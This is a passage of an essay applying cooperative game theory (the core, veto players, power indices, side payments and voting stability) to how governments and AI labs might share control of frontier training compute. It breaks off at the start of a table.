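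A board would probably face something closer to a mixed case. Some of the value lies in permits that a majority can vote to itself, and the rest is a safety benefit that disappears if the losers quit and race. For a division of control to last when three of five votes are enough to decide, the safety benefit must make up at least 40% of the total value. If four of five votes are needed, the minimum falls to 20%.

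The safety benefit has the same role here as the outside subsidy. A benefit of 0.4 is two thirds of the permits' value of 0.6, the same proportion as in the table. Members get the benefit only if they all stay, and no outsider has to pay for it.

That also shows that the condition is demanding, because a breakaway group may be able to preserve some of the safety. If safety is half the total value, the condition fails when four members can keep more than 60% of the safety without the fifth, because 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. It also fails when three members can keep more than 20%.

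The condition is easiest to meet when later members contribute more than earlier ones. Suppose one player alone secures nothing, and groups of two, three, four and five secure 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Each new member adds more than the last, as might happen if monitoring were of little use until it covered almost everyone. Game theorists call such a game convex, and it always has a non-empty core.

Treating the players as identical is a simplification. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic account for about 74% of the compute that the five leading labs use. If any group of labs could secure a benefit in proportion to its compute, those three would reject an equal split, which would give them only 60%. The only division in the core would give each lab a share equal to its share of the compute.

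In the core, no player can receive more than the others would lose by excluding that player. If four labs can secure 0.95 of the total without a fifth, the fifth can get at most 0.05. Such a division may be stable, but a small lab or a state without chips might not regard it as shared control.

### What a breakaway group could secure

Whether a board could meet these conditions depends mainly on how dangerous unrestrained development is and how much of the danger remains when one party drops out. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, makes strategic sense only if the technology brings a decisive military advantage. But the risks of conflict and loss of control are then at their highest, the paper argues, so states would do better to cooperate. If this is right, full cooperation has the highest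 value, but four players who could secure 0.9 would still leave, even though they would accept this.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models shared danger more precisely. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of a steadily advancing safety threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. In the equilibria the paper mainly studies, racing is the only outcome when risk is low, racing and pacing are both possible when risk is intermediate, and pacing is possible but permanent racing is not when risk is high. The model has only two firms and no side payments, so it can't be used to calculate the worth of groups of three or four.

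The model's assumption that danger depends only on the more capable firm does carry over. If it is roughly true of AI, four cautious labs would gain little safety while the fifth raced ahead. They would lose almost nothing by leaving out a lab that was far behind, at least until it caught up. The limit of 0.8 for any four labs therefore seems more likely to hold for an agreement among close rivals than for one that includes many labs far behind the leaders.

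A breakaway group also gains less if the others respond quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines how much the first defector from an agreement between two blocs would improve its chance of winning the race. An agreement that relies on verification may be easy to abandon suddenly, but the other side can abandon it just as fast once it detects the defection, which limits the defector's head start. The same reasoning should apply to a majority that votes itself all the permits, if the minority still has usable chips.

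The assumption about outsiders matters here. Osborne and Rubinstein include an exercise about factories that share a lake. In a version with five factories, each must spend $1 million purifying its intake for every factory that discharges untreated waste, and treating its own waste costs a factory $3 million. Each factory pays $3 million if all five treat their waste and $5 million if none do.

A factory on a lake that stops treating its waste will pay $5 million if the others stop too, but only $1 million if they continue. If we pessimistically assume the others would stop, the core is non-empty, and everyone paying $3 million is stable. If we optimistically assume they would continue, the core is empty, because every factory would rather be the one that leaves. For compute, a core calculation is only as reliable as its assumption about whether the remaining members would keep restraining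 themselves after one leaves.

A majority would also have much less to seize if the board could halt a dangerous run but not reassign permits, chips or markets. If a majority could write rules like the American chip rule of November, which favours American companies, its members might reasonably expect to gain more from excluding rivals than from including them.

### Why real majorities often last

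However, majorities in parliaments and on company boards often last for years, even though someone could nearly always offer one of their members a better deal. An empty core means only that, for any division of control, some coalition could do better for its members. It doesn't predict how soon that will happen, and it leaves out what the members expect to happen afterwards.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed a weaker idea of stability in 1944. A stable set is a collection of divisions in which no coalition can use one division to improve on another, while for any division outside the set, some coalition can improve on it with one inside. The reasoning, as Osborne and Rubinstein explain, is that a coalition should worry about where its objection will lead. On the three-member board, the lab gains at first by accepting 60% from the government, but one step later it has nothing.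 A far-sighted lab might therefore stay with its 50%.

The three equal splits between two members, with nothing for the third, form a stable set for this board. If members accept these splits as the normal way to share, a majority of two can last. But there are many other stable sets. In some, one member gets a fixed amount below one half and the other two divide the rest however they like. For example, two great powers might bargain over most of the permits while a third party received a set quota. The theory doesn't settle which convention members will adopt or who will be left out.

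Shapley (1965) proved in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that a convex game has only one stable set, its core.

The bargaining set, due to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, leads to a different prediction for the three-member board. It contains the divisions at which every objection has an answer. At equal thirds, the lab can object by proposing to split everything with the cloud company. The government can answer by matching any offer that leaves the lab better off, and still keep more than a third. If the lab and the cloud company have 50% each, the government can object by offering the cloud company 90% and keeping 10%. The lab can't match that without falling below its own 50%. Equal thirds is the only division in the bargaining set.

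In one game, a large state can take the whole prize with any one of three smaller states, and the three smaller states can take it together. The bargaining set gives the large state between 40% and 57% of the prize and splits the rest equally among the smaller states. This looks like a sensible compromise, and every game has a non-empty bargaining set. But it would be unwise to treat either the bargaining set or stable sets as a forecast, because stable sets can support a majority that shuts out a third party where the bargaining set requires equal treatment, and Osborne and Rubinstein remark that they know of few persuasive applications of these ideas.

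Procedures may better explain why majorities last. The core allows any coalition to propose anything at any time, while real institutions restrict who can propose changes and when. For instance, the European Commission initiates changes to the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. A board could allow new proposals on permits only once every three years, or require a larger majority to reopen a settlement than to adopt one. A coalition that would gain from a new division might then have no chance to vote on it.

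Theory gives only modest guidance about where such procedures lead. In *Bargaining*, Osborne (2025) considers a committee in which a randomly chosen member makes a proposal, and the process repeats until a majority accepts one. Any possible outcome can occur in equilibrium, meaning that no member could gain by changing its plan at any stage. He also considers a committee that meets repeatedly and keeps its last decision whenever a new proposal fails. In some examples, almost any division can persist, including divisions that waste part of the prize. So a majority on a compute board could in principle stay in place for years while some of the permits went unused.

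## What does a veto change, and who ends up with the power?

Giving one member of a board a veto makes a stable division possible. But if the board only divides a fixed prize, the only stable division gives that member everything. If several members have vetoes, any split of the prize among them is stable, and the members without vetoes still get nothing.

In a simple game, a coalition either takes the whole prize, worth 1, or gets nothing. A veto player is a player without whom no coalition can win. The core of a simple game is non-empty exactly when there is at least one veto player, and it then contains every division in which the veto players hold the whole prize between them. Bachrach and colleagues call this a folklore result in their work on the cost of stability.

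A division that gives the veto players the whole prize is stable. Every winning coalition must include all of them, so together its members already hold the whole prize and can't gain more. A losing coalition can't secure anything. *Stability in Coalitional Games* (Endriss, 2025) gives a version of this proof.

For the other direction, take any stable division and any player with a positive share. The other players hold less than 1 between them. If they could win without this player, they could take the whole prize and be better off, so the division would not be stable. This player must therefore have a veto. Since somebody has to hold a positive share, a stable division requires at least one veto player, and players without a veto get nothing.

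### Two governments and three labs

On a hypothetical board, the United States, China and three labs called Alder, Birch and Cedar each have one vote on who gets the permits for frontier training runs. Any three votes decide, and members can sell permits to one another. No member has a veto, so the core is empty, meaning that whatever the board agrees, some three members could all do better under a different deal.

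If the United States has a veto, a decision needs its vote and any two others. In an example where it starts with 60% of the permits and the other four have 10% each, it can vote with China and Alder to take Birch and Cedar's 20% and share it out. Birch and Cedar can then offer the United States better terms to drop China and Alder. Someone can keep making the United States a better offer until it has 100%.

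If China also has a veto, a decision needs both governments and any one lab. The labs get nothing, because the governments can replace any lab that asks for a share. Any split of the permits between the two governments is stable, whether 50-50 or 99-1, so the core doesn't determine which split they would choose. One standard way to choose is the nucleolus, which makes the worst-treated coalitions as well off as possible. *Computing the Least-core and Nucleolus for Threshold Cardinality Matching Games* (2014) notes that in a simple game with veto players, the nucleolus divides the prize equally among them, which here would give each government half the permits.

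Under unanimity all five members have a veto, and every division is in the core, including one where Cedar gets everything, so we can't use stability to predict who would get what. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, study committees in which each member gets a fixed payoff if talks break down. Under unanimity, a member's expected payoff rises with its breakdown payoff. A lab that expected to do well in an unrestricted race could therefore hold out for more than a lab that feared one, even though the institution is meant to prevent such a race.

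### How often a vote matters

The labs get nothing even though the two governments can't act without at least one of them. A power index measures the influence that comes from being needed in this way. The best-known index comes from *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954), which applied it to the United States Congress, among other bodies.

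Suppose the members declare their support for a proposal one at a time, in random order. The member whose support first turns a losing coalition into a winning one is pivotal. The Shapley-Shubik index of player i is the share of all possible orders in which i is pivotal:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here n is the number of players, P is the set of players who come before i in an order, and the sum runs over all n! orders. The term in brackets is 1 if i is pivotal and 0 otherwise.

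If only the United States has a veto, it is pivotal whenever it comes third, fourth or fifth, because the members before it can't win without it but have enough votes once it joins. Its index is therefore 3/5. Alder is pivotal only if it comes third and the United States is among the first two. The chance of this is 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10, and China, Birch and Cedar each have the same chance of being pivotal.

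If both governments have vetoes, Alder is pivotal only if it comes third, after both governments. The governments take the first two places in a tenth of all orders, and Alder comes next in a third of those, so its index is 1/30. The three labs together have 1/10, which leaves 9/20 for each government.

| Votes needed | Stable divisions | Index of each government | Index of each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
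| Any 3 of 5 | None | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 3 of 5, including the US | The US gets everything | US 3/5, China 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 3 of 5, including both governments | Any split between the governments | 9/20 | 1/30 |
| Both governments and any 2 labs | Any split between the governments | 7/20 | 1/10 |
| All 5 | Any division | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The index and the core differ because they rest on different assumptions about how a coalition forms. In the index, a lab gets credit for every voting order in which it casts the deciding vote. In the core, the governments can choose a lab after hearing every offer. If Alder wants 1/30 of the permits for its vote, Birch can ask for less, and Cedar can ask for even less.

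Bachrach, Porat and Rosenschein (2014), in *Sharing Rewards in Cooperative Connectivity Games*, accordingly treat the core as a test of stability and the Shapley value, the general form of the index, as a measure of a fair share. The value's claim to fairness rests on axioms, and Kalai and Lifshitz (2025), in *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals*, list four that together determine it: the values must add up to what the full group produces, interchangeable players must get the same, a player who never adds anything must get zero, and a player's value in two games combined must be the sum of its values in each. The index is a reasonable basis for a lab's claim to a share, but the core is a better guide to what the lab could keep if the governments were free to look for other partners.

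Changing an assumption can also change the scores a good deal. The Banzhaf index treats every coalition, rather than every order, as equally likely. With a single American veto, the United States is critical in 11 of the 16 coalitions that include it, and each other member is critical in 3 of its 16. The ratio of the American score to any other member's falls from six to one to less than four to one, so small differences between two members' scores don't mean much.

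Still, an index can show when a voting rule gives a member less power than it appears to. Endriss cites the 1957 Treaty of Rome, which gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each in the European council, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass. The other five countries' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never be exactly one vote short. Luxembourg's vote therefore could never change the outcome, and its index was zero.

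### Vetoes that nobody wrote down

Some members, such as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, have a veto because a treaty names them. Others have one because their share of a weighted vote is large enough to block decisions. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) mentions the United States' veto power in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

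Something similar could happen if the five leading labs voted in proportion to their compute. On Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025, no lab would have a veto under a two-thirds rule, and the core would be empty. Under a 75% rule, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each have a veto, because the other four labs would have only 72% of the votes without OpenAI and 74% without Google DeepMind. Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI would not have one. The choice between the two rules would therefore determine whether two companies could stably take everything. Epoch's ranges are also wide enough that a measurement error could give a lab a veto or take one away.

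### A veto that the labs hold together

The labs might ask that decisions require approval from both governments and at least two of the three labs. Any two labs could then block a decision, but no single lab could. This joint veto would raise the labs' combined index from 1/10 to 3/10.

The joint veto would not give any lab a stable share. Suppose each government has 35% of the permits and each lab has 10%. The governments can offer Alder and Birch 12% each to go ahead without Cedar, and keep 38% each for themselves. Cedar can then offer to replace Birch for 5%. The labs can keep undercutting one another until they have nothing. If the governments had no vetoes of their own, and any three votes including two labs were enough, there would be no veto player and the core would be empty.

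The labs can avoid this by always voting together as a bloc. The bloc is then a veto player and can hold any share of the prize in a stable division, whereas labs that vote separately get nothing in the core. The index rises only slightly, from 3/10 for the three labs together to 1/3 for the bloc.

But the labs' agreement to act as a bloc has to be binding. If the bloc wins 30% and gives each lab 10%, Alder and Birch would still gain by deserting Cedar and accepting 12% each. A merger would prevent this, but a promise among competitors might not, and competition authorities might object to such a promise.

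### What members without a veto can keep

Few labs would join a board that was certain to leave them with nothing. But the theorem applies only when the prize is fixed and the winners can take all of it. Suppose part of the value is a safety benefit that disappears unless all five members cooperate. If this benefit is 20% of the total, the United States and any two partners can secure only the other 80%. A division is then stable as long as no two of the other four members together hold more than 20%. For example, the United States can have 60%, with 10% each for China and the three labs.

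An equal split is stable if the safety benefit is 40%, the same proportion that a board without vetoes needs for any division to be stable. Below 40%, the veto keeps the board stable, but the shares are unequal, and a member's share can fall to nothing if the others would lose no safety by excluding that member.

Weaker members also have some protection because a veto player's gains take time. In Nunnari's model, three players repeatedly divide a fixed sum, and one of them has a veto. In each period a randomly chosen player proposes a division, which passes if the veto player and at least one other accept it. Otherwise the previous division stays in force. Nunnari finds an equilibrium in which the veto player's share gets arbitrarily close to the whole sum, whatever the starting division and however patient the players are. But it never reaches the whole sum in a finite number of periods,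 because anyone who votes with the veto player loses bargaining power later and so demands extra payment now.

The veto player's share also rose gradually in Nunnari's laboratory experiments, and faster when the players were less patient. For a single decision rather than a series, *Voting and vetoing* (Winter, 1996) finds that members without a veto earn nothing in equilibrium, though Nunnari describes their share in that model as shrinking to zero as the loss from delay disappears.

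In other models, members without a veto fare better. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* studies a similar three-player committee but considers equilibria that also rule out certain joint deviations. In these equilibria, members without a veto protect each other from losing everything if they are patient and start with large shares. Nunnari also discusses work by Diermeier and colleagues in which players allocate indivisible objects. In the stable outcomes, the two players without a veto hold equal amounts.

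Permits for training runs are also hard to divide, so this last result might fit a compute board better than a model of dividing money. However, if members can sell permits for cash, the prize becomes divisible again. Members may also lack patience. A lab that needs its next model to raise money can't easily turn down a small gain today to protect its bargaining power in five years.

Barring the veto player from making proposals could help more. Nunnari finds that giving the veto player fewer chances to make proposals only delays the outcome, but if only the other members can make them, the veto player can't improve on its initial share. The EU's rule for changing its compute threshold has part of this structure, since the bodies that can block a change can't propose one. A compute treaty could let a great power block changes without letting it propose any.

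Adding members, which Winter also considers as a remedy, can raise or lower a veto holder's power. If the government holds the only veto and three of five votes are needed, its index is 3/5. If a sixth member joins and the quota stays at three, the index rises to 2/3, because the government has more potential partners. If the quota rises to four, the index falls to 1/2.

### From votes to needs

The theorem and the index also apply where there is no formal vote. A coalition can "win" if its members have everything they need to carry out a project. The results then depend on whether the other players can replace a given player.

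Suppose a government wants a model for its own use and any one of three labs could build it. The government is the only veto player, so in the core it gets the entire gain from the project. The labs can still recover their costs, but competition removes their profit. The government's index is 3/4 and each lab's is 1/12. If the project instead needs one particular lab and any one of three governments, the positions are reversed and the lab gets the entire gain.

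Economists find the same pattern in markets between buyers and sellers. A buyer or seller has a veto only if nobody else on the same side can take part in a valuable match (*Assignment games with population monotonic allocation schemes*, 2022).

Real labs are only partly interchangeable. Suppose the project is worth $100 million with Alder, $80 million with Birch and $60 million with Cedar, after costs. The government can turn to Birch, so it must get at least $80 million, and Alder can keep at most $20 million. However valuable Alder's work is, its profit can't exceed the extra value it offers over the next-best lab.

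This gives a leading lab a reason to buy its closest rival. If Alder bought Birch, the government's best alternative would be Cedar, and the merged lab could keep up to $40 million. Buying Cedar would gain Alder nothing while Birch remained independent. If all three merged, the merged lab would become a second veto player, and any split of the $100 million between it and the government would be stable.

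When the three labs are identical, two of them gain nothing by merging. The merged lab and the independent lab still compete for the government's business, so neither gets anything in the core. The merging pair's combined index score stays at 1/6, while the independent lab's doubles from 1/12 to 1/6, so each lab would prefer that the other two merge.

A government that wants to keep control over labs therefore has reason to keep several of them capable of frontier work, by blocking mergers or giving contracts to a weaker competitor. The Pentagon could presumably sustain its dispute with Anthropic partly because other labs offered similar models. But having more competing labs also means more runs to oversee, and perhaps more pressure to race.

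### Choosing a jurisdiction

The same reasoning applies in reverse when governments compete for labs. If a lab can build its next data centre in any of several countries, no host has a veto, and each may offer tax breaks, cheap electricity or looser oversight to win the project. The governments can stop undercutting one another by forming a bloc with common rules. As with the labs, each member would then be tempted to break those rules to win the investment.

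Labs have less choice than the number of possible sites suggests. A foreign site usually needs American chips, so the United States may have a veto over a project that any of ten countries could host. Customers are also harder to replace than sites. A lab needs only one place to train a model but would like to sell it everywhere, so a market as large as the EU has some leverage over a lab wherever it trains.

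A host also gains leverage once the lab has built its data centre. The lab can walk away before construction, but in the middle of a training run it may have no spare capacity elsewhere, so the host can veto the run by cutting off the electricity. A careful lab would ask for guarantees in advance or spread its capacity over several countries, while an agency that wanted governments to be able to stop runs might prefer that the lab do neither.

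### The price is deadlock

Vetoes make a division of oversight stable by making it hard to change, even when it needs to change. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines veto players as individual or collective actors whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. He argues that change becomes less likely as their number grows, as their preferences diverge, and as each collective actor becomes more united.

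In the European Community's Council of Ministers, for example, every government could once block decisions in practice. The Single European Act of 1987 brought in voting by qualified majority. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, reports that the members then introduced hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market within five years. This is only one case, and the governments that gave up their vetoes presumably already wanted a single market, so the new voting rule can't fully explain the result.

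Experiments support this. *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) reports that committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than those without one. Veto players were also less willing to compromise than other members. The experiments in Sung's dissertation on veto bargaining found the same delays, even though participants had a clear reason to hurry, because the money at stake shrank by 5% or 50% each time a proposal failed.

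Suppose a cautious government wants to limit training runs to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a moderate government wants 10<sup>26</sup> and a lab wants 10<sup>27</sup>. Each has a veto and prefers limits closer to its own, counting every tenfold step as equal. If the limit is 10<sup>26</sup>, nobody can change it, because the lab would block a lower limit and the cautious government would block a higher one. The moderate government's veto makes no difference, because the other two between them already block everything it would. Tsebelis calls a veto player in this position "absorbed".

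A fixed limit becomes looser, however, as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, each party's preferred limit will be about ten times lower after two years. The compromise limit of 10<sup>26</sup> will then be exactly what the lab wants, and the lab will veto any reduction. After four years the lab will want 10<sup>25</sup>, and all three parties will agree that the limit is too high. Even then, the lab will accept nothing below 10<sup>24</sup>, although the cautious government will want 10<sup>23</sup>.

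Deadlock can stop a temporary majority from doing something rash, but whether it is harmless or useful overall depends on what happens when the board can't agree. As Tsebelis puts it, the value of stability "crucially depends on the position of the status quo". If labs need the board's approval to start a frontier run, deadlock prevents all runs, which might be expensive but would at least keep members from training anything dangerous. If labs can train freely unless the board agrees to stop them, any member with a veto can keep a run going. Labs in the United States can train freely by default today, so a board that gave everyone a veto over new limits would mostly preserve their freedom to race.

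Deadlock may also shift power to people outside the board. Tsebelis suggests that when a political system can't produce change, judges or bureaucrats may make policy themselves. With compute, officials could do this by interpreting an outdated threshold, or a cloud company could do it by deciding on its own whether to cut off a customer.

A board could reduce the problem by choosing a better default. For instance, the founding agreement could lower the compute limit by a factor of three every year unless all the veto players agreed to keep it where it was, so that deadlock would tighten the rules. But estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely that the schedule could lower the limit far too quickly or far too slowly, and any veto player that benefited from the mistake could block a correction.

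## What if control cannot be bought or compensated?

In most of the examples so far, players could compensate each other in full. A government that wanted a lab's vote could give it some permits, and the lab gained exactly what the government gave up. Real labs and states can do this only in part. This rules out some agreements but makes others more stable, because nobody can bribe a member to leave.

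As Martínez Mori and Toriello explain in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2026), payoffs are transferable if there is some divisible, tradeable good, usually money, that all the players value linearly, meaning that the last million dollars is worth as much to a player as the first. Under this assumption, some sum of money would make up for losing security or prestige, even if these can't change hands themselves, and the other players have the money and can deliver it.

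### What labs and states can hand over

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts the possible payments between countries into three kinds: resources for building AI (such as compute and data), access to finished AI systems, and a share of the financial proceeds. Cash is the most flexible because the recipient can spend it on AI resources, access to AI systems, or something unrelated to AI. A public fund could also buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally, so that payments would rise with the companies' profits.

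Compute and model access are less like money. Chips are of limited use to a country without engineers, data and reliable electricity, and a supplier can switch off access to a model. As Dennis and colleagues point out, a country that has built its public services around a foreign model may be more vulnerable than it was before the gift.

Some kinds of security can be shared. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit, because a satellite collision would harm everyone. Dennis and colleagues suggest that AI for defending computer networks could be shared for similar reasons. But a military lead is valuable because the rival lacks it, so two rivals can't divide it between them. Neither the United States nor China could probably pay the other enough to accept second place.

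Companies value being ahead mostly for the money, so it should be easier to compensate them for giving up a lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. When they race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research. The labs race because each bears only part of the risk it creates and because each wants the prize. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%.

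These percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't measure it. Gan sets the labs' sensitivity to the contest at whatever level reproduces an assumed racing speed, and takes the 75% from another group's worked example. Still, if the contest matters anywhere near this much, labs that pooled the commercial prize and divided it by a fixed formula would have much less reason to hurry. The White House Accord doesn't pool the prize, so in the model each lab still gains as much from speeding up, and the race doesn't slow.

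*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about two players deciding when to deploy a very powerful AI system. In the model, each player would suffer a catastrophe whoever caused it, so even an enormous potential loss gives neither a reason to wait. Their timing depends on the gap between the winner's payoff and the loser's, so giving the loser a large enough share of the prize removes the reason to rush.

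This remedy works only if the prize can be shared, but Tan also assumes that the winner would dominate the loser militarily and politically. One proposed way to share the prize is a windfall clause, in which companies promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. That would transfer money, but it would not stop the winner from dominating the loser. Prize-sharing is therefore more promising for competing labs in one country than for rival states.

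### Benefit-sharing as a payment for consent

Most recent work on benefit-sharing concerns countries that have no frontier labs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes pooling resources so that nations can benefit from AI without paying for fully independent programmes. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Other proposals would use trade, including access to chips, as a reward for joining.

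All of these would be side payments in return for a country's promise to let inspectors in or not to build certain systems. Dennis and colleagues compare such bargains with the "Atoms for Peace" programme, through which the United States promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons.

There is also a moral case for sharing, which is in tension with this use. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, based on human rights, the luck of where people are born, and the many generations whose knowledge each invention builds on, among other grounds. If they are right, a rich country that shares benefits only with those who sign may be setting conditions on something it already owes. But an unconditional benefit gives nobody a reason to sign. One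 option would be to guarantee everyone a basic level of benefit and set conditions only on anything above it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also distinguish a claim to benefit from the technology from a right to a say in how it is governed, though they think both probably hold. A country could receive all the money it was owed and still object that it had no vote on the rules. Payment can even come with terms that reduce the independence the country wanted. Dennis and colleagues mention deals that would require a recipient to use the provider's cloud service or forbid it to develop competing models.

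### What the law allows

A lab that paid a competitor to slow down would also risk breaking American antitrust law. When competitors agree to restrict output or divide markets, courts usually rule the agreement illegal without weighing its benefits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) considers what this means for a plan in which all labs pause when one lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

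There would be little legal risk if each lab independently decided to pause. A contract that obliged every lab to pause would be much riskier, because it would restrict research and the supply of models. Labs could instead each sign a separate agreement with the same outside auditor, who would tell all of them when to stop. Felstead thinks this might at least persuade a court to weigh the benefits, though it could still look like a coordinated restriction. A legally required pause would not violate antitrust law.

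Governments are better placed than labs to pay for restraint. A legislature could order a pause and compensate the labs that lost most from it. A promise from antitrust officials not to prosecute would protect labs less than such a law, because states and private companies could still sue.

Corruption law restricts payments in the other direction, from labs to governments. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act makes it a crime for American companies to pay foreign officials to win or keep business. A lab might lawfully fund a public data centre as an open condition of an agreement, but it probably could not pay the minister who casts the country's vote.

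### The core without transfers

When players can't transfer payoffs, an analyst must describe what a coalition can achieve as a set of outcomes, with a payoff for each member, rather than as a single number. Under the standard definition, which Conitzer and Sandholm give in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, a coalition blocks a proposal if it can achieve an outcome that is better for all its members. The core contains the feasible proposals that no coalition blocks.

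Their example of an empty core has three players, x, y and z. Suppose they are states that each want a partner for a joint inspection programme, and that only pairs can run one. A state without a partner gets 0. The other payoffs are:

| Pair | x gets | y gets | z gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| y and z | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| z and x | 1 | 0 | 2 |

So x prefers to pair with y, y with z, and z with x. If x and y pair up, z can win y over, x can then win z over, and y can win x back. The core would also be empty with payments, for the same reason as on the three-member board.

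Payments do matter if the three can also run a joint programme that gives each of them 1.2. Without payments, this programme is stable, because in every pair one of the two would get only 1 and would refuse to leave. With payments, x and y could leave and split their 3 into 1.5 each. An equal three-way programme therefore needs to be worth only 3 in total to be stable without payments, but 4.5 with them.

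Herbert Scarf found a general condition in 1967 that resembles the timetable test. The core is non-empty if, for every timetable that keeps all players fully occupied, the full group can provide any list of payoffs that each coalition in the timetable could give its own members. In the example, every pair can give both its members 1, so the condition requires that the full group can give all three players 1. Martínez Mori and Toriello note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agreement that fails it may still be stable.

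They apply this approach to public goods, where members pool resources but can't divide the result like cash. For example, three bus riders might each pay a transit agency $1. One lives in the suburbs and needs a long, expensive line, while the other two could take their $2 and run a short downtown line with frequent buses. If the agency spends everything on the long line, it may lose the two downtown riders. An inspection agency could face the same problem if it spent most of its members' money on sites that only one of them worried about.

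### How payments can upset a stable vote

A compute limit is also hard to divide, because the same number applies to everyone. Suppose the two governments and the lab from the deadlock example vote on a limit, but any two of them can now decide, so nobody has a veto. As before, the cautious government wants 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the moderate government 10<sup>26</sup>, but the lab now wants 10<sup>28</sup>. Counted in tenfold steps from 10<sup>25</sup>, these are positions 0, 1 and 3. Each government loses 1 for every step between the limit and its own position, while the lab cares three times as much and loses 3 per step.

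Without payments, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> is stable, no matter how strongly the lab wants a higher one. Only the lab wants to raise the limit and only the cautious government wants to lower it, so neither can get a second vote.

Now suppose they can pay one another. At 10<sup>26</sup> the lab loses 6, so it offers the moderate government 3 to vote for 10<sup>28</sup>. The moderate government loses 2 from the higher limit but comes out 1 ahead, and the lab's loss falls to 3. The cautious government, now losing 3, offers the moderate government 1.5 to go back to 10<sup>26</sup>, which leaves both better off than under the lab's deal. The lab can then make an offer to the cautious government, and so on.

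No combination of a limit and payments would end this. The two governments can always hold their joint loss to 1, the moderate government and the lab to 2, and the cautious government and the lab to 3. In a stable arrangement, no pair loses more than these amounts. Each party belongs to two pairs, so the three together can lose at most half of 1 + 2 + 3, which is 3. But their smallest possible total loss is 5, at a limit of 10<sup>28</sup>, so the core is empty.

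Payments have an advantage here, because they let the lab's stronger preference count. The three lose a total of 7 at 10<sup>26</sup> and 5 at 10<sup>28</sup>. But these totals leave out everyone else. If a limit of 10<sup>28</sup> would endanger the public, allowing payments would let the lab buy a dangerous rule, at least until someone outbid it. A treaty that banned payments for votes on safety limits would be more stable and probably safer, though it would give members with a lot at stake less chance to be heard.

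### Deciding several things at once

The middle position is stable only because the limits lie on a single scale. Suppose a five-member board has to choose between a moratorium on large runs, a licensing system and simple reporting. Two members rank them in that order. Two others prefer licensing, then reporting, then a moratorium. The fifth prefers reporting, then a moratorium, then licensing. Whichever option the board chooses, a majority prefers another, because the moratorium beats licensing by three votes to two, licensing beats reporting by four to one, and reporting beats the moratorium by three to two.

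The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura showed in 1979 how many options a vote can include before this becomes possible. The Nakamura number of a voting rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. If a decision needs three of five votes, the number is 3. For example, members 1, 2 and 3, members 3, 4 and 5, and members 1, 2 and 4 are all winning coalitions, but nobody belongs to all three. If a decision needs four of five votes, the number is 5, because each minimal winning coalition leaves out one member and it takes five of them to leave out everybody.

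If there are fewer options than the Nakamura number, at least one option is always stable. If there are as many or more, some combination of preferences leaves no stable option. Requiring three votes out of five therefore guarantees a stable option when there are two options, and requiring four out of five guarantees one when there are up to four. If a member has a veto, every winning coalition includes that member, so there is always a stable option among any finite number of options.

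A compute limit can take any value, so counting options doesn't help. Stability instead depends on how many separate questions, or dimensions, the board decides together. Joseph Greenberg proved, also in 1979, that a rule requiring k of n votes guarantees a stable policy in d dimensions only if k/n is greater than d/(d + 1). His result assumes that the range of policies is bounded and that no member ranks a compromise between two policies below both of them.

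| Questions decided together | Share of votes must exceed | Votes needed on a board of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 5 |

Dividing permits among five members is a four-dimensional question, because any four shares determine the fifth. By Greenberg's test, only unanimity guarantees a stable division. This agrees with the earlier finding that a board without vetoes can't divide a fixed prize in a stable way.

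Suppose three states must now decide on a compute limit and a number of inspections a year, and any two of them can decide. The cautious state wants a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and no inspections. The ambitious state wants 10<sup>27</sup> and no inspections. The suspicious state wants 10<sup>26</sup> and 20 inspections. Each state prefers the package with the shortest straight-line distance to its own, counting ten inspections as equal to a tenfold change in the limit. The table shows how far each package is from what each state wants.

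| Package | Cautious state | Ambitious state | Suspicious state |
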